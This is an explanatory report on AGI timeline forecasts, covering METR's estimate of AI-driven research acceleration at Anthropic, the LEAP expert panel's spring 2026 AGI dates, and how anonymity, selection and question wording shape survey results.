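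METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

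METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research but called this estimate very uncertain. Employees said they mostly used AI as an assistant and that few of its contributions were fully autonomous.

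The staff's estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity differs from the company's progress.

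The second reason can explain much of the gap even if the employees were right. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes to human work and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the human work 12 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast.

Employees may also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. If AI builds a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the task is ten times faster, but the chart may be worth very little. In a survey of 349 technical workers that spring, METR (2026) tried to avoid this problem by asking how much more value they created with AI instead of how much time it saved. This is a better question for judging a company's progress, although respondents still have to estimate the answer.

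METR's findings support part of the case for inside knowledge. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and one prominent outside forecaster had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Company employees had been saying for some time that research was accelerating, and outsiders who saw the data came to agree. Unreleased models also made a modest difference. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, gave the acceleration as 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

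According to KSL, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This counts against the idea that the company always exaggerates its progress. It also fits the suspicion that whether the company benefits from making progress look fast or slow depends on the document, since a risk report is more reassuring if progress looks slow.

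Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning limits on computing power, data or ideas that could slow progress. METR wrote that it had seen no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding had changed several times during the project.

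Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with the main finding that AI was making the company's research faster, but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine precisely.

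One sceptic of a runaway acceleration wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones. Other critics doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw from the work. It takes no money from AI companies, and it said that none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time. But it had acknowledged in May that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Outside researchers who spend 11 weeks with employees may also adopt some of their assumptions.

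The index may also exaggerate improvement in messier work, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. What employees see at one company may not hold at another. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data on its own models soon afterwards and found only a small acceleration on a similar measure, although its staff also found AI very useful in their research.

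METR's report supports what Anthropic's employees said about the recent past more than it supports their forecasts for 2030. At METR's central estimate, the four years and two months from the end of October 2026 to the end of 2030 would contain about eight years of progress at the earlier rate. They would contain between five and six years' worth if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and more than twelve if it were three times as fast. Nobody has shown how much progress a Nobel-level discovery requires, so even knowing Anthropic's current speed exactly would not settle whether the 91% are right.

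## The LEAP expert panel and other forecasters compared

Anthropic compared its own staff with the American public, so its study can't show how much AI specialists elsewhere agree with either group. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, covers more of the field. Roughly every month, the institute asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of highly accurate forecasts.

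### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, which began in June 2025. In total, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

The institute wanted experts whom governments were likely to consult. It found computer scientists through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and economists through their publications and conference appearances. It found industry staff through lists of contributors to large models and a database of well-funded AI companies, and policy specialists through think tanks. It also let invitees recommend other people, and asked them to name two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

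Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The completion rate was 11% for policy specialists, between 8% and 9% for computer scientists and economists, and only 3.5% for industry staff. Invitees probably recommended most of the panel's other 59 experts.

LEAP includes few insiders. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who responded. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Some panelists also skip questions they have inside information about, so the answers contain even less inside knowledge than the list of employers suggests.

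People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about dangerous AI, were also over-represented, making up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. To correct both imbalances, the institute gave some answers more weight than others so that the panel resembled the invitees in employer, ties to effective altruism, age, experience and several other traits. The weighting barely changed the results.

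This is better protection against nonresponse bias than the AI Impacts surveys have. But although weighting made the 8% from leading companies count for 16%, it only gave more weight to the opinions of the staff who joined. If those who declined expected much faster progress, the weighted result would still not reflect that.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public get $8 a survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29. Participants also explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute gives prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations.

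The institute invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 agreed to take part. They had earned the title in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The public sample had about 1,400 people, most of whom had already put a lot of effort into earlier studies by the institute. Their answers are weighted to match the US population in age, education, income, party and other traits, but they may still be unrepresentative because most Americans probably wouldn't spend half an hour a month forecasting AI.

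### What a standing panel can and can't show

Unlike AI Impacts, LEAP can follow individuals from one survey to the next. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from its first survey, asking how much AI would have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

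Among people who answered both times, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to LEAP. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages, with about 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one. Two separate samples could have shown the rise in the average, but not how many people had raised or lowered their forecasts.

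The institute has to know who gave each answer to follow people in this way, so the survey can't be strictly anonymous. Murphy and colleagues quote panelists' explanations without naming them. Company staff have less protection than they would with an unsigned online form, but the institute can check their forecasts later and reward the accurate ones.

For questions that ask for a probability, the institute uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r* can expect a score of

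p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The expected score is lowest when *r* equals *p*. A panelist who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 for answering 30% and 0.25 for answering 50%. Exaggerating therefore lowers the panelist's expected reward, at least if the reward rises evenly with accuracy. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top forecasters could still tempt people to give extreme answers.

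The incentive is much weaker for AGI, because it will be decades before anyone can score a forecast about 2050. The institute hopes that accuracy on near-term questions will help identify people whose long-term forecasts deserve more attention.

A standing panel also loses members. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, and by only 4% between the second and third. The institute shares the results with the panel too, so later answers may drift towards the group's earlier ones.

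LEAP's format can also separate uncertainty from disagreement, which the averaged curves of AI Impacts mix together. LEAP often asks each person for three values, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the outcome will fall below them. The institute fits a curve to each person's answers and divides the total variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of the individual averages

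The variance in the experts' forecasts can be split into how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree with each other. Across the questions in the first three surveys where this split was possible, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. Those questions weren't about when AGI will arrive, but the results suggest that a wide range of expert forecasts reflects each expert's own uncertainty about as much as disagreement between experts.

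### The AGI dates of spring 2026

The panel's AGI dates come from its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it did.

LEAP's full definition of AGI requires a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The baseline is human performance in 2025, and running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

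Parts of this definition are stricter than they look. A system that met the standard in 299 out of 300 office occupations would not count as AGI. A model that a company kept for its own use would not count either, however capable, because the system has to be on the market. This could matter because many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to hold back their best research systems. The definition is lenient in other ways, since it excludes physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person.

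A footnote to LEAP's summary describes the milestone differently, as exceeding "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. If any panelists had the harder test in mind, they would probably have given later dates.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

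Reports of this result usually give only the year 2050 and omit the assumption that the event happens this century. Multiplying each percentage by 80% gives the probability without that assumption.

| By the year | Chance if most panelists agree before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Without the assumption, a forecaster with these answers gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. That chance rises to 50% once the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts this at about 2057. The superforecasters' year would move from 2047 to about 2054 if their forecasts were spread the same way.

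These dates are approximate, because they treat the group's median answers as if one person had given them all. Some panellists are much more sceptical. Someone who gives a 40% chance of agreement before 2100 does not reach 50% in any year this century. That person still gives LEAP a conditional year, which counts as much as anyone else's in the median of 2050. A sceptic who thinks AGI will come soon or not at all could make the published year earlier.

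For the AI Impacts date for HLMI, respondents had to accept a different condition, that science would continue without major disruption. LEAP's published question doesn't include that condition, so its missing 20% could cover a war, a ban on advanced AI or a technical dead end, as well as panelists never agreeing on whether a system qualifies.

The panel's later surveys cover other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June survey, in which many questions asked panelists to assume a particular pace of AI progress. The next survey was about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a forecast ten-year increase in life expectancy if AI progresses rapidly. Quoting that forecast without its condition would be a mistake, as would quoting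 2050 alone.

### Forecasting what colleagues will say

In its AGI question, LEAP asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will take a certain view. Its first survey had a similar-looking question about a "rapid" scenario, but there LEAP asked for something else.

That question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer without help. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Experts' answers averaged 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

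When Murphy and colleagues first released the results on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A reader objected that panelists had forecast each scenario's share of votes, not its probability. A panelist who is 51% sure that three in ten colleagues will choose the slow scenario and another who is 99% sure would both answer 30%.

The size of the error depends on how united people expect the panel to be. Imagine a panelist who gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance. If it happens, this person expects 90% of colleagues to choose it, and if it doesn't, 5% will choose it anyway. The expected share is then

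0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

which is close to the panelist's real probability of 20%. But another panelist might think the rapid scenario impossible and expect 22% of colleagues to be so impressed by AI that they choose it anyway. This person would also answer 22%. The published average can't show how many panelists reasoned in each way. If most of them expected near-unanimous votes, it is a fair estimate of their average probability, and if not, it could be far off.

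In an online discussion, one of the survey's own forecasters described the 23% as a probability, then apologised and said the mistake showed that the question was too confusing to be useful.

A co-author of the report defended the format because the institute can score the answers against a later panel vote, even when the outcome is a matter of judgment. That is a good reason to ask the question, since nobody could objectively measure whether the world of 2030 was "rapid", but it doesn't justify reporting the answer as a probability. The institute eventually accepted this and corrected its online announcement on 25 November, and then the report.

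The reader also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. The author replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagreed that much about AI in 2025, their forecasts for 2030 partly reflect disagreement about the starting point.

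The 2026 AGI question avoids the main problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will vote that AGI has arrived. The 80% is therefore a probability, but of a vote rather than of AGI itself. Panelists might recognise AGI late or announce it too early. There may also be no panel to vote in 2050, because the institute has committed only to running LEAP for at least three years.

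### Industry staff, academics and superforecasters

LEAP's summary of the spring 2026 survey doesn't give separate AGI dates for industry staff and academics. The first three surveys did compare the professions, on questions such as how much electricity AI would use and how well it would do at difficult mathematics. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups two at a time on 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 comparisons. They found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%), where chance would produce about 20.

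The excess over 20 means little, because many of the forecasts were closely related. For example, the same people might forecast the same quantity for 2027 and 2030. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees are optimistic.

This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's staff poll as much as it seems to. Most of LEAP's industry experts didn't work for the five leading companies, and groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal moderate differences reliably. The finding does suggest that working in the AI industry doesn't by itself make people expect much faster progress than professors do. Working at Anthropic may still have that effect, or Anthropic may attract people who already expect fast progress.

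The heads of the leading AI companies expected faster progress than the panel did. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In the same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, suggesting in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years. None of them gave a definition as detailed as LEAP's. But unlike anonymous respondents, they made their forecasts under their own names, so anyone can hold them to account.

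Superforecasters' predictions were closer to the experts' than to the public's. In the first three surveys, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. They expected less progress than the experts in 26% and more in only 4%. By spring 2026, though, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on two important questions. They gave a slightly earlier year for AGI, and they expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Experts expected AI to reach that rate by 2030, and the public by 2037.

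A tournament the institute ran in 2022 suggests that superforecasters have changed their minds considerably. Before ChatGPT came out, about 30 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. In 2026, superforecasters' median answers imply about a 40% chance that LEAP panelists will agree by 2047 that AGI exists.

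The 12 to 15 experts in the same tournament had already given a 45.5% chance by 2050, slightly more than the 40% that the LEAP experts' answers imply for that year. Because the tournament group was so small and answered a different question, this doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. 80,000 Hours finds that every type of forecaster it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. Experts and superforecasters now agree much more closely than they did in 2022, mostly, it seems, because the superforecasters changed their estimates.

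### The dates side by side

The table compares forecasts from several groups. The years in brackets allow for the chance that LEAP's condition is never met.

| Group | Asked | People | What has to happen | 50% year | Names or track records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Names not published, no track records |
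| The same researchers | December 2024 | As above | FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | As above |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 339 on the panel in 2025 | Most panelists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation | 2050 if it happens by 2100 (about 2057) | The institute knows names and is building track records |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 60 on the panel in 2025 | As above | 2047 if it happens by 2100 (about 2054) | Chosen for their track records, mostly in geopolitics |
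| Metaculus users | April 2023 | Not reported | One system passes a set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | 2031 | The site scores users' past forecasts |
| Conjecture staff | April 2023 | 18 | As for Metaculus | 2030 and 2035 most common | Names not published, no track records |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | 103 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Between 2029 and 2031, if those who gave no date expect a long wait | Names not published, no track records |

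The 50% years are not all calculated the same way. LEAP's is the median of the panelists' own 50% years, while AI Impacts takes its date from an averaged curve. The Metaculus forecast is also more than three years older than LEAP's.

The table leaves out *AI 2027*, the scenario that Field and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, and its dates are not necessarily the years by which its writers saw a 50% chance of AGI.

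Some differences shrink when people answer the same question. Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel are only three years apart, far less than the 26 years between the experts' own 25% and 75% dates. Conjecture's staff and Metaculus users were also close, although the staff may have started from the Metaculus number.

LEAP and AI Impacts are harder to compare. AI Impacts' HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, so it ought to come later than LEAP's AGI. Yet the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed put HLMI eight years before the LEAP experts' conditional date for AGI, and about fifteen years before their unconditional date. Matching the definitions more closely would widen the gap.

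The wording of the two questions may partly explain the difference. LEAP's question covers "every" non-physical occupation, so it resembles the question about full automation of labor as much as the one about HLMI. LEAP's date also falls between the dates published researchers gave for those two questions. The LEAP experts may therefore be no more cautious than the published researchers.

Cybernews used an easier definition, which probably explains some of the gap between its respondents' dates and LEAP's. We can't tell how much, because nobody has asked the same people about both definitions.

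The gap between LEAP and METR's staff is harder to explain by definitions alone. Jurkovic's definition, based on remote jobs, also leaves out physical work, yet more than half of METR's employees gave a date before the end of 2030. LEAP's question is stricter because it covers every non-physical occupation, limits the cost and requires most panelists to agree. These differences could add several years to the forecast. But even assuming that a majority will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived, the median LEAP expert gives only a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the inside knowledge and self-selection of METR's staff.

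### What the AAAI survey asked

One widely quoted survey seems to contradict all the early dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published it in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question was about a method, not a date. Scaling means using more computing power and data with broadly the same techniques, and a researcher can doubt that this will be enough while expecting someone to find better techniques soon. Suppose a respondent gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035. If it fails, the respondent sees a 40% chance that a new method will succeed by the same year. The total chance by 2035 is

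0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%

This respondent would count among the 76% but have a 50% date slightly before 2035. At least 19 of the Cybernews respondents similarly combined doubts about current methods with an early date.

Conversely, someone might believe that scaling will eventually work but that building enough power stations and data centres will take forty years. That person would disagree with the 76% and still give a later date than many of them.

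The AAAI result also depends on what respondents counted as a current approach. Besides making models bigger, AI companies change how they train them and give them new tools, and researchers may disagree about whether such changes are new ideas or part of the current approach. If AGI arrived in 2032 through a long series of these changes, both sides could claim to have been right about scaling.

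## How anonymity and selection change the answers

Almost every survey in the comparison left respondents' names out of its results, including those whose respondents gave the latest dates for AGI. Anonymity alone can't explain why most of METR's staff expect AGI by the end of 2030 while published researchers put HLMI in 2042. It may still have changed the answers within each group, because people risk different things by speaking openly. Selection could explain much larger differences, since each survey went to different people and only some of them responded.

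### Pressures that anonymity can and can't remove

An engineer at a frontier company who thinks AGI is forty years away may not want to tell a manager, because the company raises money on the expectation that AGI will come much sooner. A founder may keep the same view from investors for a similar reason. In a university department, an early date may be the more embarrassing answer. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that academics might mock anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion.

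Anonymity could therefore lead company employees to give later dates for AGI and academics to give earlier ones. In a survey that mixes the two groups, these shifts could cancel out, and the unchanged average would wrongly suggest that nobody had been withholding their real views.

Some employees fear speaking openly. In June 2024, thirteen former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Axios interviewed more than two dozen unnamed sources about safety disputes at the two companies. Some researchers reportedly wanted to halt all training of new models, while others were sure that people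 would always be able to control them.

Sharing an AGI forecast is probably less risky for employees than complaining about safety. The heads of several AI companies predict AGI within a few years, so an employee who agrees loses nothing by saying so. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Canadian members of parliament that staff discuss their views openly on Twitter. "It's not a secret insider opinion," he said, according to openparliament.ca. But employees choose whether to post, and those who think AGI is far off may say nothing.

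Anonymity doesn't change the answers of people who would already say what they believe. An engineer might join an AI company without a firm opinion, receive shares, spend three years among colleagues who expect AGI by 2030, and eventually expect it too. Her shares and her colleagues may have shaped her forecast, but she would write 2030 on a signed form as readily as on an anonymous one.

Some social pressure also remains in anonymous surveys. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk on whether AI could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, which anonymous polling could reduce but not eliminate.

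### Why 23 colleagues may not feel anonymous

Conjecture received 23 responses from across its teams. In a group that small, leaving names off the form gives little protection, because other details can identify people. Suppose a form asks which of six teams someone belongs to and whether their job is technical. That makes twelve possible combinations for 23 people, so some will probably apply to only one person.

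People can also be recognized by their opinions. Colleagues who talk about AGI every day may be able to guess who rejected the premise of the question. Someone who realizes this may choose a date near the middle of the expected range, and the poll would then understate how much the staff disagree. This could have contributed to the narrow range of 50% dates at Conjecture, although hiring and the Metaculus forecast could also explain it.

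Individual respondents are harder to identify among the 1,334 people who answered Anthropic's staff poll. But employees answering their own company's questionnaire still have to trust that nobody will look up who wrote what. An outside organiser might make that trust easier. Sarma and colleagues recommend, for broader reasons, that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

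AIWI, a nonprofit that promotes protections for AI company employees, runs an anonymous survey of staff at six frontier companies. It asks about raising concerns at work, not about AGI dates. AIWI advises respondents to use their own device and network, lets them skip any question, including the one about their employer, and stores any contact details separately from the answers.

AIWI also has to keep impostors out of its survey. It recruits through routes that give it some idea of who is answering, asks trivial questions that only staff should be able to answer, and checks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the form. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but further down it says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. Both statements could be true in some sense if the metadata can't identify anyone, but a nervous employee who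 reads the whole page might decide not to take part.

### What anonymity costs

The less organisers know about their respondents, the harder it is to detect false or repeated answers. Suppose 50 people fill in an online form and 10 of them expect AGI within two years. If one of the 10 submits the form six more times, that share rises from 20% to 29%. Giving each respondent a personal link prevents this, but it also creates a record of who has answered.

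When respondents are anonymous, organisers also can't ask them to explain their answers, as Goertzel and colleagues could in 2009. Someone who writes "2028" may have tested an unreleased model or misread the question.

Anonymous respondents also can't build a track record, because nothing connects their answers from one survey to the next. Giving each respondent a lasting code could partly solve this without revealing names. Kestin and Soares collected no identifying information, but they matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk. Over several years, a similar method could show whether people who expect AGI soon also make accurate forecasts about the next year's models. Some respondents would drop out. Even at a single evening event, 40 of the 129 people who answered beforehand did not answer afterwards.

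People may also take less care when nobody can hold them to their answers. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012), in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, tested this in three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes made the students more willing to report embarrassing things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. The students also put less effort into answering. A careless respondent can admit to something untrue, so more embarrassing admissions don't necessarily mean more honesty, although researchers had often assumed they did.

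These results don't transfer directly to AGI surveys, because the students were describing themselves and nobody can yet check an AGI date. But forecasting AGI takes more thought than recalling one's own behaviour, so a lack of effort could distort the answers at least as much. Some people would probably give a round number or repeat a date they had recently read.

Accountability can improve answers. In surveys about voting, people report more accurately when organisers warn them that their answers will be checked against public records. LEAP's prizes for accurate forecasts may have a similar effect.

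### Measuring the pressure

An organiser could measure how anonymity changes answers by randomly giving half the respondents an anonymous form and the other half a form that shows their names to colleagues. Suppose 200 people complete each version. If 60% of the anonymous group and 75% of the named group expect AGI by 2035, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. This would be good evidence that some people exaggerate when colleagues can see who they are. The Conjecture survey had only 23 respondents, so the two halves would have had to differ by about 40 points to rule out chance.

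Some people would refuse to complete the named version, so the organiser would also need to report how many dropped out of each half. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a gap between the halves appeared only because cautious people had left one of them. Even if the dropout rates matched, the anonymous group could be both more candid and less careful.

Another method, randomised response, protects people even if the organiser knows their names. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you expect AGI within ten years?" If the coin lands heads, they say yes whatever they think, and if it lands tails, they answer truthfully. A yes reveals very little about any one person, but the organiser can still estimate how many people would truthfully say yes.

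If 100 people take part, about 50 get heads and say yes automatically. If 70 people say yes in total, the other 20 must come from the roughly 50 who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20 out of 50, or 40%. In general, if *y* is the share who say yes and *p* is the true share,

y = 0.5 + 0.5p, so p = 2y − 1

In this version, only a yes is protected, because anyone who says no must have got tails and must really mean it. At a company where the awkward opinion is that AGI is far away, the organiser should reverse the question and ask, "Do you think AGI is more than twenty years away?"

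The coin also adds a lot of noise. With 100 respondents and a true share of 40%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, compared with 10 for a direct question. Matching that precision with the coin would take 3.5 times as many people. With 23 respondents, the margin would be about 37 points, too wide for the method to be useful at a small company.

People also have to follow the instructions, and some don't like saying yes when the truth is no. In the example, about 30 of the 50 people who get heads would have to give a false yes. If 10 of them refuse, the total falls from 70 to 60 and the estimate falls from 40% to 20%. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) examined the method in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults. They found that respondents were unable or unwilling to use it properly, and questioned whether it had ever worked. AI engineers would presumably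 understand the coin toss, but they might still refuse to give a false answer.

A list experiment, also called the item count technique, avoids the coin. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements, such as "I have a doctorate", and the other half see the same three plus "I expect AGI within ten years". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.8, about 40% of the second group must expect AGI within ten years. (A person for whom all four are true still gives the answer away, so the harmless statements need careful choosing.)

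Holbrook and Krosnick report in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* that, in a national telephone survey, this technique produced significantly lower estimates of voter turnout than a direct question did. This suggests that some nonvoters claimed to have voted when asked directly. Results from online surveys have been mixed, possibly because researchers designed the lists differently.

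No AGI survey appears to have used randomised response or randomly assigned people to named and anonymous versions. AI Impacts could run such a comparison, since it already assigns question formats at random and gets about 2,000 answers a round. The comparison would be more informative at a frontier company, where people have more to lose, but the company would have to allow publication of the result.

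### Four filters before an answer

People choose a field and then an employer, survey organisers decide whom to invite, and invitees decide whether to reply. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely than others to get through each stage, so small differences at each one can have a large combined effect on who responds.

The table shows an invented example that starts with a population in which 10% expect AGI soon, a ratio of one to nine. If people who expect it soon are twice as likely as the rest to work on AI, the ratio among people who work on AI becomes two to nine, which means 18% of them expect AGI soon. Each later stage multiplies the ratio again.

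| Stage | How much likelier people who expect AGI soon are to pass it | Share expecting AGI soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | | 10% |
| Choose to work on AI | 2 times | 18% |
| Join a particular company | 2 times | 31% |
| Receive an invitation | 1.5 times | 40% |
| Reply | 1.5 times | 50% |

In the example, half of the respondents expect AGI soon, although nobody lied or changed their mind. Whether the 50% is misleading depends on what the organiser claims it represents. If the claim is about the company's staff, the true share is 31%, and the difference comes only from who was invited and who chose to reply. If a news report says that half of all AI specialists expect AGI soon, the true share is 18%.

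In real surveys, selection can make the forecast dates earlier or later. Conjecture's hiring and Dreyfus's refusal to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey probably made the dates in those surveys earlier, but AI Impacts' shortage of researchers from frontier companies may make its dates later.

Differences in reply rates can distort a survey even if the mailing list is perfect, and an organiser who sees only the replies usually doesn't know how likely each group was to answer.

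Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people and 100 reply, 50 of whom expect AGI soon. If none of the 900 who didn't reply expect it soon, the true share is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If all of them do, it is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The replies alone can't rule out any share in between. Inviting 20,000 people and getting 2,000 replies would leave the range just as wide, because its width depends on the response rate. At the 65% response rate that Müller and Bostrom got with the AGI conferences, the same split would give a range from about 33% to 68%.

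Few people would believe the extremes of the wider range, but narrowing it requires an assumption about how much the two sides' response rates differed. If neither side was more than three times as likely to reply as the other, the true share is between 25% and 75%. Lowering that limit to one and a half times narrows the range to between 40% and 60%. The survey data can't show which limit is right.

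Demographic checks, such as AI Impacts' comparison of response rates across groups, also rely on the assumption that people who replied hold similar opinions to people in the same group who didn't. For example, a list might be half academics and half company researchers, with half of each group expecting AGI soon. If 15% of those who expect AGI soon reply in each group and 5% of the others do, the response rate is 10% in both groups. The check would show no problem and weighting by employer would change nothing, but 75% of respondents would expect AGI soon, compared with 50% of the full list.

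The Harvard poll shows how little these checks can reveal. Its respondents had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was about 50%, compared with 5% for a similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Academics and people who had read a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to the rest of the audience's, so weighting the sample by occupation or familiarity would have left most of the gap. Kestin and Soares also changed the question by asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may account for some of the difference, but the audience's decision to attend probably mattered more.

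### Named interviews

Some AI researchers have given their opinions on camera under their own names. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high.

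Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are over-represented. It has also released only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded, so viewers don't yet know whether the other ten hold similar opinions. The only person from Anthropic in the series, Jeffrey Ladish, no longer works there.

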